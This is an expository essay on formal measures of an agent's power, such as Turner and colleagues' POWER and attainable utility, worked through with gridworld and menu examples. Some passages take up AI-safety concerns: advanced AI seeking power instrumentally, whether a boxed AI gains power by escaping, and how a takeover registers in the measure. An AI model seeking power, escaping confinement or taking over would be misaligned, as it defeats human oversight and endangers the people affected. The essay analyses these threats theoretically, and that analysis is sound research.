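# Formal measures of an agent's power and how they depend on its beliefs

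## Background: goals, plans, values and beliefs

A formal measure of power assigns a number to an agent in a situation, and the number should track how much the agent could bring about from there. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot, a program or anything else that chooses among actions and does better or worse by some standard. Most of the measures start from the everyday idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this idea with money, which helps with many goals, and physical restraint, which makes most goals harder to pursue. The difficulty is making "ability", "goal" and "range" precise enough to calculate with.

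One reason to measure an agent's power formally is to help predict its behavior. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, who write on the risks of advanced AI, have suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power as a means to almost any goal. Critics reply that this projects human drives onto machines that need not have them. Turner and his co-authors wanted to prove theorems that could clarify the dispute, so they first had to define power.

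A designer might also want to restrain an agent. A robot told to cross a room may kick a credit card under the fridge on the way because its designers didn't think to penalise that. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proposes penalising an agent for changing its ability to complete various other tasks, in the hope that it stays able to do what its designers really wanted. Penalising gains in power would work similarly, if designers could measure those gains.

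In an interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that when a robot breaks his vase, the harm seems to come from what he can no longer do with it, much more than from what the robot can no longer do. He wondered whether researchers track the robot's abilities because they already know which actions the robot has. Turner agreed that this was a big part of the reason, since nobody has a good way to write down a human's possible actions. He added that if the robot stays able to do the right thing and the human stays able to correct it, there is a limit to how much the human can lose. But this limit holds only to the extent that the robot's abilities are a good proxy for the human's, and he conceded that they are not always.

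### Power to and power over

Filan's vase relates to an old disagreement in political theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes. Some theorists define power as power over other people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, and for the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Other theorists define power as power to do things. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future good, and Hanna Pitkin noted that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able".

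Most formal measures of power capture "power to" achieve outcomes rather than "power over" other people, so a castaway alone on an island rich in resources could score well on them. Turner and his co-authors explicitly take this approach. They adopt what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is a capacity, whether or not its holder ever uses it.

The theorist Steven Lukes objected in 1974 that defining power as an ability hides the conflict between people, which is what most students of power care about. By 2005 he had accepted that power is a capacity, and he and others now treat power over people as one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the power to do things and power over people are too different for any single account. The formal work fits more easily with Lukes's later view, since a model can include other people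 among the things that help or hinder an agent's plans. But a formal measure describes the ability of one agent at a time, and a high score does not by itself show that anyone else has lost anything.

### A world of five cells

The usual setting for these measures comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to collect reward through its actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces the main quantities with a vertical strip of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, numbered here 1, 2 and 3 from the top down, and moves one cell up or down at each step. The run ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and no other move gives any reward.

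A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next; here it is just the cell that the agent occupies. The *actions* are up and down. The *transition probabilities*, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the strip they are all 0 or 1, which makes this world *deterministic*. The *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to each action in each state, and it plays the part of the agent's goal. (Some authors, Turner and his colleagues among them, attach the reward to the state alone.)

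States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because one can always expand the state to include whatever part of the past still matters.

The reward function specifies the agent's goal, and the other ingredients describe the world. Turner and colleagues define a "rewardless" MDP, which has no reward function, and consider how an agent would fare in it under many different reward functions. Much of the theory of power depends on this separation of goal from world.

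A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. It is the formal counterpart of a plan, except that it also covers states the agent never expects to reach.

To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The standard choice is the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends (provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that everything stops at the next step, so that an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans as if it had about ten steps to live.

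The choice of $\gamma$ matters even with only five cells. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so the agent has a reason to go down in cell 3 but no reason to prefer any action elsewhere. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in cell 2 has no reason to hurry, because it can go to cell 1 and back without reducing its total reward. With $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it takes the shorter route.

### What a state is worth

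The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The *optimal value*, $V^*(s)$, is the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$. It satisfies a recursive condition, the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

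In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. If we know the values of the neighbouring states, we can therefore calculate a state's value by looking one step ahead instead of over an endless future.

The quantity inside the brackets is called the *action value*, $Q^*(s,a)$. It is the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state, and $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*$ available in $s$. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and all of its optimal policies have the same values.

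For the strip with $\gamma = 0.9$, we can solve the equation by hand, working back from the reward. The end cells are worth 0 because nothing happens after the agent enters them. The agent can step from cell 3 straight into the reward, so cell 3 is worth 1. Cell 2 is one step further away, so it is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and cell 1 is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

| Cell | $Q^*$ for up | $Q^*$ for down | $V^*$ |
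|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

Going up is the wrong move in all three cells, but it is worse in some than in others. After going up from cell 3, the agent can turn round and still collect 0.81, whereas going up from cell 1 ends the run with nothing. Several measures of power are based on differences of this kind, between what an agent could still achieve after one action and after another.

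The table also depends on the goal. If the reward moves to the top cell and the layout stays the same, the values reverse, so cell 1 is worth 1 and cell 3 is worth 0.81. A single $V^*$ therefore measures how well placed an agent is to achieve one goal. Measuring power requires combining many goals, and the measure that Turner and his colleagues call POWER is essentially an average of $V^*$ over many reward functions.

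### Beliefs

The calculation so far used the true transition probabilities and assumed that the agent can see which state it is in. In practice, agents seldom know the true probabilities or their current state. An agent instead has a *world model*, its own account of how states follow from actions and what it will observe, and this model may be wrong.

The agent may also see only part of the state. Someone in a maze, for example, sees only the walls nearby, and a dozen different places may look the same. This setting is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. An agent in it can act as well as possible by keeping a *belief state*, a probability distribution $b(s)$ over the states it might be in, given everything it has seen and done.

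Bayes' rule determines how the belief should change. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; p(o \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum is a prediction: it carries the old belief forward through the action. The factor in front corrects the prediction, by giving more weight to the states in which the observation was likely.

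The hidden state need not be a location. It can just as well be a fact about how the world works, and this use matters more for power. Suppose that an agent in cell 2 knows the strip but has no idea which end pays, and gives each end a probability of one half. Then it notices a sign pointing down, of a type that points the right way four times in five. By Bayes' rule the probability that the reward lies at the bottom rises to

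$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

The value of cell 2 to this agent depends on what it knows about the reward's location. If it knew where the reward was, it would walk there and collect a discounted 0.9. Without the sign, any plan has an even chance of ending in the wrong cell, so the best it can expect is half of that, 0.45. After seeing the sign, it can expect $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The agent is in the same cell with the same two moves available in all three cases, so anyone who wants to measure its power has to decide which of these values to use.

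Murphy shows how to treat an agent's belief as the state of a new decision process, to which the Bellman equation again applies. Solving this equation determines, in principle, how an uncertain agent should act, including when it should make an effort to gather information. The computation is infeasible for all but small problems, so real systems rely on approximations.

"Optimal" can thus mean best given how the world is, or best given what the agent believes. If the sign is wrong, an agent that trusts it and walks down does what is best given its beliefs but gets nothing.

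### Surprise

An agent is surprised, in the plain sense, when what happens differs from what it predicted. Reinforcement learning has a narrower quantity that serves for most of the arguments about power. Let $V(s)$ be the agent's own estimate of what a state is worth. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, its *prediction error* is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

This is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of its new state, minus the value it had expected beforehand. It is called the temporal-difference error, and learning programs use it to correct their estimates, raising $V(s)$ when the error is positive and lowering it when the error is negative. The error reflects only surprises that bear on the goal, so $\delta$ stays at zero if the agent expected the wall of cell 2 to be blue and finds it green.

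For an agent that knows the strip and walks down from cell 1, the first step gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, the second gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$, and the last gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The value of its position rises from 0.81 to 1 only because the reward gets nearer, and the discount factor accounts for exactly that. This is a *never-surprised agent*, one whose predictions always come true. The standard example is an optimal planner with a correct model of a deterministic world.

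An optimal agent can still be surprised. If the floor is slippery, so that each attempted step fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was, cell 3 is worth about 0.976 instead of 1. An agent that knows this and steps down from cell 3 will see an error of about $+0.024$ if it succeeds and about $-0.098$ if it slips. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel, so a correct model rules out surprise only on average.

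An agent can also avoid surprise without being optimal. For example, one that walks up from cell 1 expecting to get nothing is not surprised when it gets nothing. An agent can even hold false beliefs and never find out, if they are about places it never goes.

Suppose a planner is locked in a room but knows the code for the door. Its estimate of what it can achieve, for any goal outside the room, already includes walking out. By that estimate, it seems to gain nothing when it leaves, although someone watching from the corridor would say it had become much more powerful.

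## How attainable utility and POWER are built

Whether the planner in the locked room gains anything by walking out depends on what "can achieve" means and how many goals we consider. Turner starts with a single goal and uses *attainable utility* to mean how well an agent expects to achieve that goal from its current situation.

### One goal: what an agent could do and what it will do

An agent can estimate its prospects by asking how well it *could* do if it made the best possible choices from now on, or how well it *will* do given the choices it expects to make. Someone who could learn Greek in two years of steady practice, but knows they drop every course after a month, has good prospects by the "could" estimate and poor ones by the "will" estimate.

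Turner relates the "could" estimate to the optimal value $V^*$. The "will" estimate is closer to an *on-policy* prediction, the value $V_\pi$ of the policy the agent follows. For example, an agent in cell 2 of the five-cell strip could collect a discounted reward of 0.9, but it can expect only about 0.38 if it chooses each move by coin toss. The two estimates are equal for an agent that always plans optimally.

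The "will" estimate requires the agent to predict its own later decisions. Turner left this step as a black box because nobody knows how to formalise it for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The measure he and his colleagues later built avoids this problem by using the "could" estimate.

Both estimates depend on the agent's beliefs. Turner warns that attainable utility reflects these beliefs, not necessarily what could or will happen. The agent that trusts a wrong sign in the strip still has a high attainable utility.

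In his post *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner claims that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. He imagines someone in a maze whose only goal is to reach a grey tile. Losing access to the tile is a huge setback, but it feels like one only to a person who understands the maze well enough to realise what happened. One of the readers who tested the idea in the comments replied that a person with no idea how the maze works never expected to reach the tile, and so has no sense of having lost anything.

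Slider, a commenter, described a taxi driver whose passenger announces an address. The driver's plans change completely, and Slider thought this should count as an impact. Turner answered that a driver who doesn't care where they go has learned something, but their attainable utility hasn't changed. I think we can accept this answer more as a choice about what to measure than as a discovery about feelings. Attainable utility measures how well the agent can do, not how much it must change its plans to do it.

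### Many goals: the POWER formula

A prisoner whose only wish is to sit in a cell has perfect attainable utility but very little power. Turner and colleagues therefore average attainable utility over a *goal distribution*, $\mathcal{D}$, which is a probability distribution over reward functions. This average is useful to someone who knows the environment but not the goal the agent will have, such as a designer who hasn't settled the details of the reward.

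They start from the average optimal value, $\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}[V^*_R(s)]$, which is the best that an agent could do from state $s$, averaged over possible goals weighted by their probability. They find two faults in this measure. First, it includes the reward $R(s)$ that the agent collects just for starting in $s$, which it can't control. Second, it grows without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, if each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the average optimal value of a dead end, a state that the agent can never leave, is 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, although the agent is equally helpless in both cases.

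POWER corrects both faults:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state and leaves the future rewards, weighted by $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on. These weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The fraction in front is the inverse of this sum, so it rescales the weights to add up to 1. POWER is then a weighted average of the reward per step, from the next step onwards, that an agent could secure for a randomly drawn goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, whatever the discount factor.

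One can also use the Bellman equation to write the same quantity as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_R(s')\Big].$$

In this form, the maximum is taken inside the average. The agent knows its goal and picks the best action for it, while the person measuring POWER averages over goals. The formula uses the true transition probabilities $p$, so by default it describes what an agent could do if it knew how the world works. Attainable utility instead uses the agent's beliefs. Making POWER reflect those beliefs requires replacing $p$ with the agent's own model.

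Turner and colleagues check the formula on small cases in which every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The dead end has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent can visit the second state but has to come straight back, its POWER is

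$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$. It can enjoy the second state only every other step. So POWER depends on whether the agent can hold on to a good outcome as well as on whether it can reach one.

The scale of the rewards matters too. If one goal in the distribution had rewards up to 100 while the rest had rewards up to 1, the average would mostly measure the ability to achieve that one goal. The uniform distribution avoids this by drawing all the rewards from the same range, but that is an assumption about how to compare goals, which the formula doesn't justify.

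### The room and the door

Suppose the locked room example has four final outcomes, and an agent that settles on one keeps it forever. One outcome is available in the room and the other three in the hall beyond the door. Each goal assigns each outcome a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and assigns no value to time spent in the room or the hall before settling. The discount factor is so close to 1 that the few steps to the hall make no difference. The agent knows whether the door works.

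POWER is now the average value of the best outcome within reach. To find this for $n$ outcomes, note that the best of them falls below some number $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $x^n$. The average of the best is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\, dx = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The agent has one outcome and a POWER of 1/2 when the door is sealed, and four outcomes and a POWER of 4/5 when the door is usable.

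An agent with no choice at all still scores 0.5, because some goals happen to favour the outcome in the room and others don't, and luck alone gives an average of one half. The 0.8 should therefore be compared with 0.5, not with zero.

The difference of 0.3 is also an average over all goals, so a working door may matter a great deal to an agent with a particular goal, or not at all. The door adds nothing for the quarter of goals for which the outcome in the room is the best of the four, and it adds 0.4 on average for the rest.

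Each additional outcome raises POWER by less than the one before. A second outcome would add about 0.17 to the sealed room's POWER, while a fourth adds only 0.05 to that of the first three. POWER reaches 0.9 with nine outcomes and 0.99 with ninety-nine. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. POWER reaches this limit if the agent can move to any state in a single step and stay there.

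### Menus and unknown tastes

Economists valued sets of options in nearly the same way decades earlier. David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses an "opportunity set", or menu, and later picks one item from it. A person who knew exactly what they would want later could value each menu by its best item, so two menus combined would be worth just as much as the better of the two.

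Kreps replaced this last condition with a weaker one he called preference for flexibility, under which a menu is at least as good as any part of it. A person may then strictly prefer the combined menu to either of the menus it combines. For example, a diner who books a table for next week without knowing whether they will want fish or meat would rather go somewhere that serves both.

Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that such a model could measure freedom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the proposal and quotes Arrow's view that "the notion of freedom must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". Arrow also thought that a usable concept of freedom must be able to rank any two menus. He assumed that the person's future taste will be one of several utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The person first chooses a menu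 $A$, then learns their taste, then takes the best item. The freedom that the menu offers is

$$U_p(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \max_{a \in A} u_j(a).$$

Foster applies this to Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and would rather avoid fights, and on other nights she wants fights and would rather avoid dancing. Both moods are equally likely. The table shows how much she values the best film on each menu.

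| Films on offer | Dancing mood | Fighting mood | Arrow's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Balanced film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dance and balanced | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Dance and fight | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each film alone is worth 0 on average, but the dance film and the fight film together are worth 4, because she can choose after she knows her mood. Adding the balanced film doesn't change this value, since she would never pick it.

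Arrow's sum has the same structure as the average optimal value. Tastes correspond to reward functions, their probabilities to the goal distribution, and the menu to the outcomes an agent can reach. POWER also accounts for time and chance, because the items on the menu in a Markov decision process are whole courses of action, whose results may be uncertain.

Options are valuable in both models because the choice comes after the taste or goal is known. Foster discusses a variant, due to the economist Amartya Sen, in which people must pick an item before they learn their taste. If Kamala had to do this, every menu in the table would be worth 0 to her on average. Similarly, an agent that had to commit to one of the four outcomes before it knew its goal would average 0.5, whether the door was sealed or usable.

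Foster also shows that if one taste is certain, a menu is worth as much as its best item under Arrow's measure, which corresponds to measuring the optimal value for a single goal. If all possible preference orders are equally likely, the measure can rank menus by the number of items on them. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had arrived at the same ranking in 1990 without using preferences. The door example also depends only on the number of options, since its value is $n/(n+1)$.

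Foster considers counting options profoundly arbitrary, and the same worry applies to POWER. If the three outcomes in the hall were so alike that every goal valued them equally, they would count as one, and the usable door would give a POWER of 0.67 instead of 0.8.

Some comparisons hold whatever probabilities are chosen. Foster calls one menu better than another in "effective freedom" if its best item is at least as good as the other's under every possible taste, and strictly better under at least one. This test leaves many pairs of menus unranked, but it ranks the two versions of the room. Everything available with the door sealed is also available with the door usable, so the agent can do at least as well on every goal. The goal distribution affects the size of the difference but can't reverse it.

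Turner and colleagues stipulate a probability distribution over goals and use it to calculate the value of a state. Kreps instead starts with a person's choices among menus and asks what future tastes would explain them, but in his model more than one set of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, get an essentially unique set of possible tastes by considering a richer collection of menus. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu because they want to commit themselves. POWER can't represent this preference, because it assumes an optimal agent, which can always ignore an option it doesn't want.

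Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that even when the set of tastes is known, the existing models can't separate the tastes from the person's beliefs about how likely they are. In Arrow's formula, doubling a taste's probability and halving its utilities leaves its contribution to the sum unchanged, so no one can tell from choices among menus which version is right. Sadowski's remedy is to observe how the choices change when the person receives information. POWER has the same ambiguity between how probable a goal is and how much its rewards count, and the theorist has to settle both by assumption.

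In the economic models, the person doesn't know what they will want. An agent with a POWER of 0.8 may have known its goal all along, and Turner and colleagues stress that their theory doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about it. In that case, the average describes how well the agent would do with goals it doesn't have. Kreps's diner has a clear reason to care about the length of the menu, but it is less obvious that this average should matter to an agent that already knows its goal.

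Arrow later supported the flexibility interpretation only "mildly" (Arrow 2006, *Freedom and Social Choice*). *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) separates two things that a single menu combines: "freedom", which is an agent's influence over the parts of an outcome that concern the agent, and "power over others", which is its influence over the parts that concern other people. POWER doesn't separate them, so if one of the outcomes in the hall was locking somebody else up, it would count towards the 0.8 like any other.

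### Actions that seek power

With a number for every state, one can compare actions by where they lead. In the definition that Turner and colleagues give, action $a$ seeks more POWER than action $a'$ at state $s$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a')}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\big].$$

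The expectation covers cases where the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose that the agent has a key to the locked door, and that the key breaks off in the lock one time in three and leaves it sealed for good. Trying the key leads to a POWER of 0.8 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3, an average of 0.7. Settling for the outcome in the room leads to 0.5, because the agent then has nothing left to choose. So trying the key seeks more POWER than settling. (Because the inequality isn't strict, two actions with equal averages each count as seeking more than the other; in informal use people mean the strict version.)

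An action can count as power-seeking whatever the agent's motives. An agent that wants only one of the three outcomes in the hall still takes a power-seeking action when it walks through the door. Its POWER drops to 0.5 a moment later, when it settles on that outcome. Even an agent that often seeks power in this sense will usually give it up in the end. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments most reward functions favour the power-seeking action, but their proof is for optimal agents, which take such actions only where doing so serves their goals.

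The definition compares an action with another action available at the same moment, not with the agent's present POWER. The two comparisons can give different answers. In the room with a usable door, the agent seeks more POWER by walking into the hall than by settling where it is (0.8 versus 0.5), but it already had 0.8 before it moved. Turner and colleagues show more generally that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is close to zero when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

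If the door locks behind the agent, the agent can reach only three outcomes from the hall and has a POWER of 0.75 there. Walking through the door still counts as seeking more POWER than settling in the room, even though it leaves the agent with less POWER than it had before.

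## Why an agent that foresees everything never sees itself gain

The planner that knows the door code has a POWER of 0.8 before it leaves the room, because POWER counts everything it could reach by leaving. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, raised this problem after a talk that Turner gave in June 2020 under his forum name, TurnTrout. Miles wanted to be able to say that an AI confined to a "box" gains power by getting out. But if the AI can already think of a good plan for getting out, he asked, doesn't it already have the power it would gain by escaping?

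Turner called this "the big issue" with defining power by optimal value. He answered that an agent with consistent beliefs about the future doesn't expect to gain power, but it can see itself gain or lose power when something surprises it. If he were in a box he thought was too hard to escape from, he would see himself as much more powerful only once someone unexpectedly let him out. Elsewhere he wrote that confining a superintelligent AI to a box barely reduces what it could achieve, and he wondered whether anything short of shutting it off would change its optimal power by much.

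### Impact as prediction error

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the POWER paper with Turner, had made the same point a few months earlier in the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on Turner's proposal to penalise an agent for changing its power. Turner had equated the impact that people feel, a change in their beliefs about how well they can get what they want, with the prediction error $\delta$. Shah replied that an optimal agent in a deterministic world never changes these beliefs while it carries out its plan. By Turner's definition, then, nothing such an agent does has any impact on it. If it planned from the start to take over a factory, its attainable utility already included the factory.

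We can check this for a single goal. Suppose the agent has taken $t$ steps, and add up the rewards it has collected and the value of what is still to come, all discounted back to the start:

$$G_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} r_{t-1} + \gamma^t V^*(s_t).$$

One more step changes this total by

$$G_{t+1} - G_t = \gamma^t \big[r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \gamma^t \delta_t.$$

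In a deterministic world, the Bellman equation gives $V^*(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$ whenever the agent takes an optimal action. The bracket is therefore zero at every step, and $G_t$ keeps its starting value $V^*(s_0)$ until the end. The table shows an agent moving down the five-cell strip from cell 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Position | Discounted reward so far | $V^*$ | $V^*$ discounted to the start | Total $G_t$ |
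|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The values in the $V^*$ column rise until the agent collects the reward, then drop to zero. Each step of an optimal plan that brings no reward divides $V^*$ by $\gamma$, which raises it by about 11% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. If we measured impact by the raw change in $V^*$, it would be positive at each of the first two steps and negative when the agent collects the reward. The prediction error avoids this by counting the reward received and allowing for the delay.

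### Chance doesn't help on average

Shah used a deterministic world because it makes the point easiest to see. Turner replied that an optimal agent also expects no impact in a random world. He called this conservation of expected attainable utility.

The reason is that $V^*(s_t)$ already averages over everything that might happen next. If the agent takes an optimal action, the Bellman equation makes $V^*(s_t)$ equal to the average of $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the prediction errors average zero. The total $G_t$ can now go up or down, but its average after the next step, given everything so far, equals its present value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. The usual example is the money of a gambler in a fair game, who may win the next round but on average neither gains nor loses.

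The slippery floor described earlier is a case of this, since the errors for stepping down successfully and for slipping cancelled on average.

Turner modelled his name for this on the "conservation of expected evidence", a rule about beliefs. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you, on average, more confident of something, you should be more confident of it today. Likewise, an agent that expects to find itself better off than it thought has set its estimate too low.

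The same calculation covers actions that aren't optimal. For any action $a$, the average prediction error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is never positive, since $V^*(s)$ is the largest of the action values. In the original strip, where the floor isn't slippery, going up from cell 3 gives $0.81 - 1 = -0.19$. So an agent that knows its optimal values can expect to lose by acting badly, but there is nothing it can do from which it should expect to gain.

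### POWER can rise a little and fall a lot

So far we have considered only the agent's own goal. POWER averages over many goals, and the agent's actions will usually be bad for most of them. It also leaves out the reward for the present state and doesn't track rewards already collected. Its changes therefore follow a different rule. The derivation below is ours, starting from Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER.

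Take any action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m(s')$ be the mean reward of a state $s'$ over the goal distribution. In the second form of the POWER formula, the agent picks the best action for each goal separately. If we make it take $a$ whatever its goal, it can only do worse or equally well, so

$$\text{POWER}(s) \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $a$. Rearranging the first form of the formula for the state $s'$ gives

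$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s')\big] = m(s') + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s').$$

Substituting this into the inequality, we get

$$\text{POWER}(s) \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[m(s')\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{POWER}(s')\big].$$

In words, a state must already have most of the POWER of any state the agent can reach from it in one step. We can rewrite this as a limit on the gain the agent can expect:

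$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{POWER}(s')\big] - \text{POWER}(s) \;\leq\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{POWER}(s') - m(s')\big].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected gain per step is at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Suppose that a one-way corridor leads to a state with a POWER of 0.8, that this state has a mean reward of 0.5, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent in the corridor has only one move, so the inequality becomes an equality:

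$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.77.$$

Stepping out of the corridor raises the agent's POWER by only 0.03. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would raise it by 0.003. Both this gain and the rise of $V^*$ in the strip occur because the agent has moved closer to something it knew it could reach.

Small gains can add up over a long journey. If every cell of a corridor and the state at its end have a mean reward of 0.5, then an agent $n$ steps from the end has a POWER of $0.5 + 0.3\gamma^n$. At ten steps this is about 0.60 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.77 for $\gamma = 0.99$. So even if it foresees its whole journey, the more impatient agent, with $\gamma = 0.9$, would see a total gain of about 0.2 over those ten steps. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected gain over $n$ steps of any fixed plan is at most $1-\gamma^n$. A takeover therefore raises the agent's POWER only to the extent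 that it takes a long time relative to the horizon set by the discount factor, and a quick and certain takeover hardly raises it.

The inequality doesn't limit losses, because it only sets a minimum for the agent's POWER before it moved. Consider the room with four possible outcomes, one inside and three in the hall. Suppose the agent's favorite outcome is in the hall and is worth 0.9 for each step it spends there. The discount factor is close to 1, so we can ignore the delay in reaching the hall.

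| Moment | Attainable utility per step for the agent's own goal | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, door usable | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| In the hall, door still open | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Settled on its favourite outcome | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the agent settles, it permanently gives up three outcomes, and its POWER drops by 0.3. The agent never wanted those three, but most of the goals in the average would have favoured one of them, so settling is a loss for those goals. The agent's POWER does not rise when it leaves the room, and it falls sharply when the agent gets what it wants.

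If the agent can step between two states in either direction with certainty, applying the inequality both ways gives the limit of $1-\gamma$ that Turner and colleagues proved for such pairs. If there is no way back, the inequality still limits gains but not losses.

### Lucky gains

The limit applies to the average gain, so an agent that takes a chance and succeeds can still see a large gain. The agent with the unreliable key has a POWER of 0.7 before it tries the door, because for every goal, trying the door is at least as good as staying in the room. If the key works, its POWER rises by 0.1, and if the key breaks, its POWER falls by 0.2. The key works two times in three, so the changes cancel on average.

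The gain is larger when success is less likely. If the key worked one time in a hundred, the agent's POWER would start at 0.503 and rise to 0.8 once the door opened, a gain of nearly 0.3. In this setting, the change in POWER mostly measures how lucky the agent was. An agent with a reliable key ends up in the same hall with the same options, but its POWER hardly changes on the way there.

A similar result holds when power is defined without averaging over goals or discounting, as in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). On that paper's simplest definition, one decision tree gives an agent at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that the other does. An agent at the start of a decision tree can obtain any lottery that it could obtain after choosing a branch, because it can plan to choose that branch and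 then make the same later choices. Its power in this sense can therefore never rise through its own choices, whereas POWER allows small increases.

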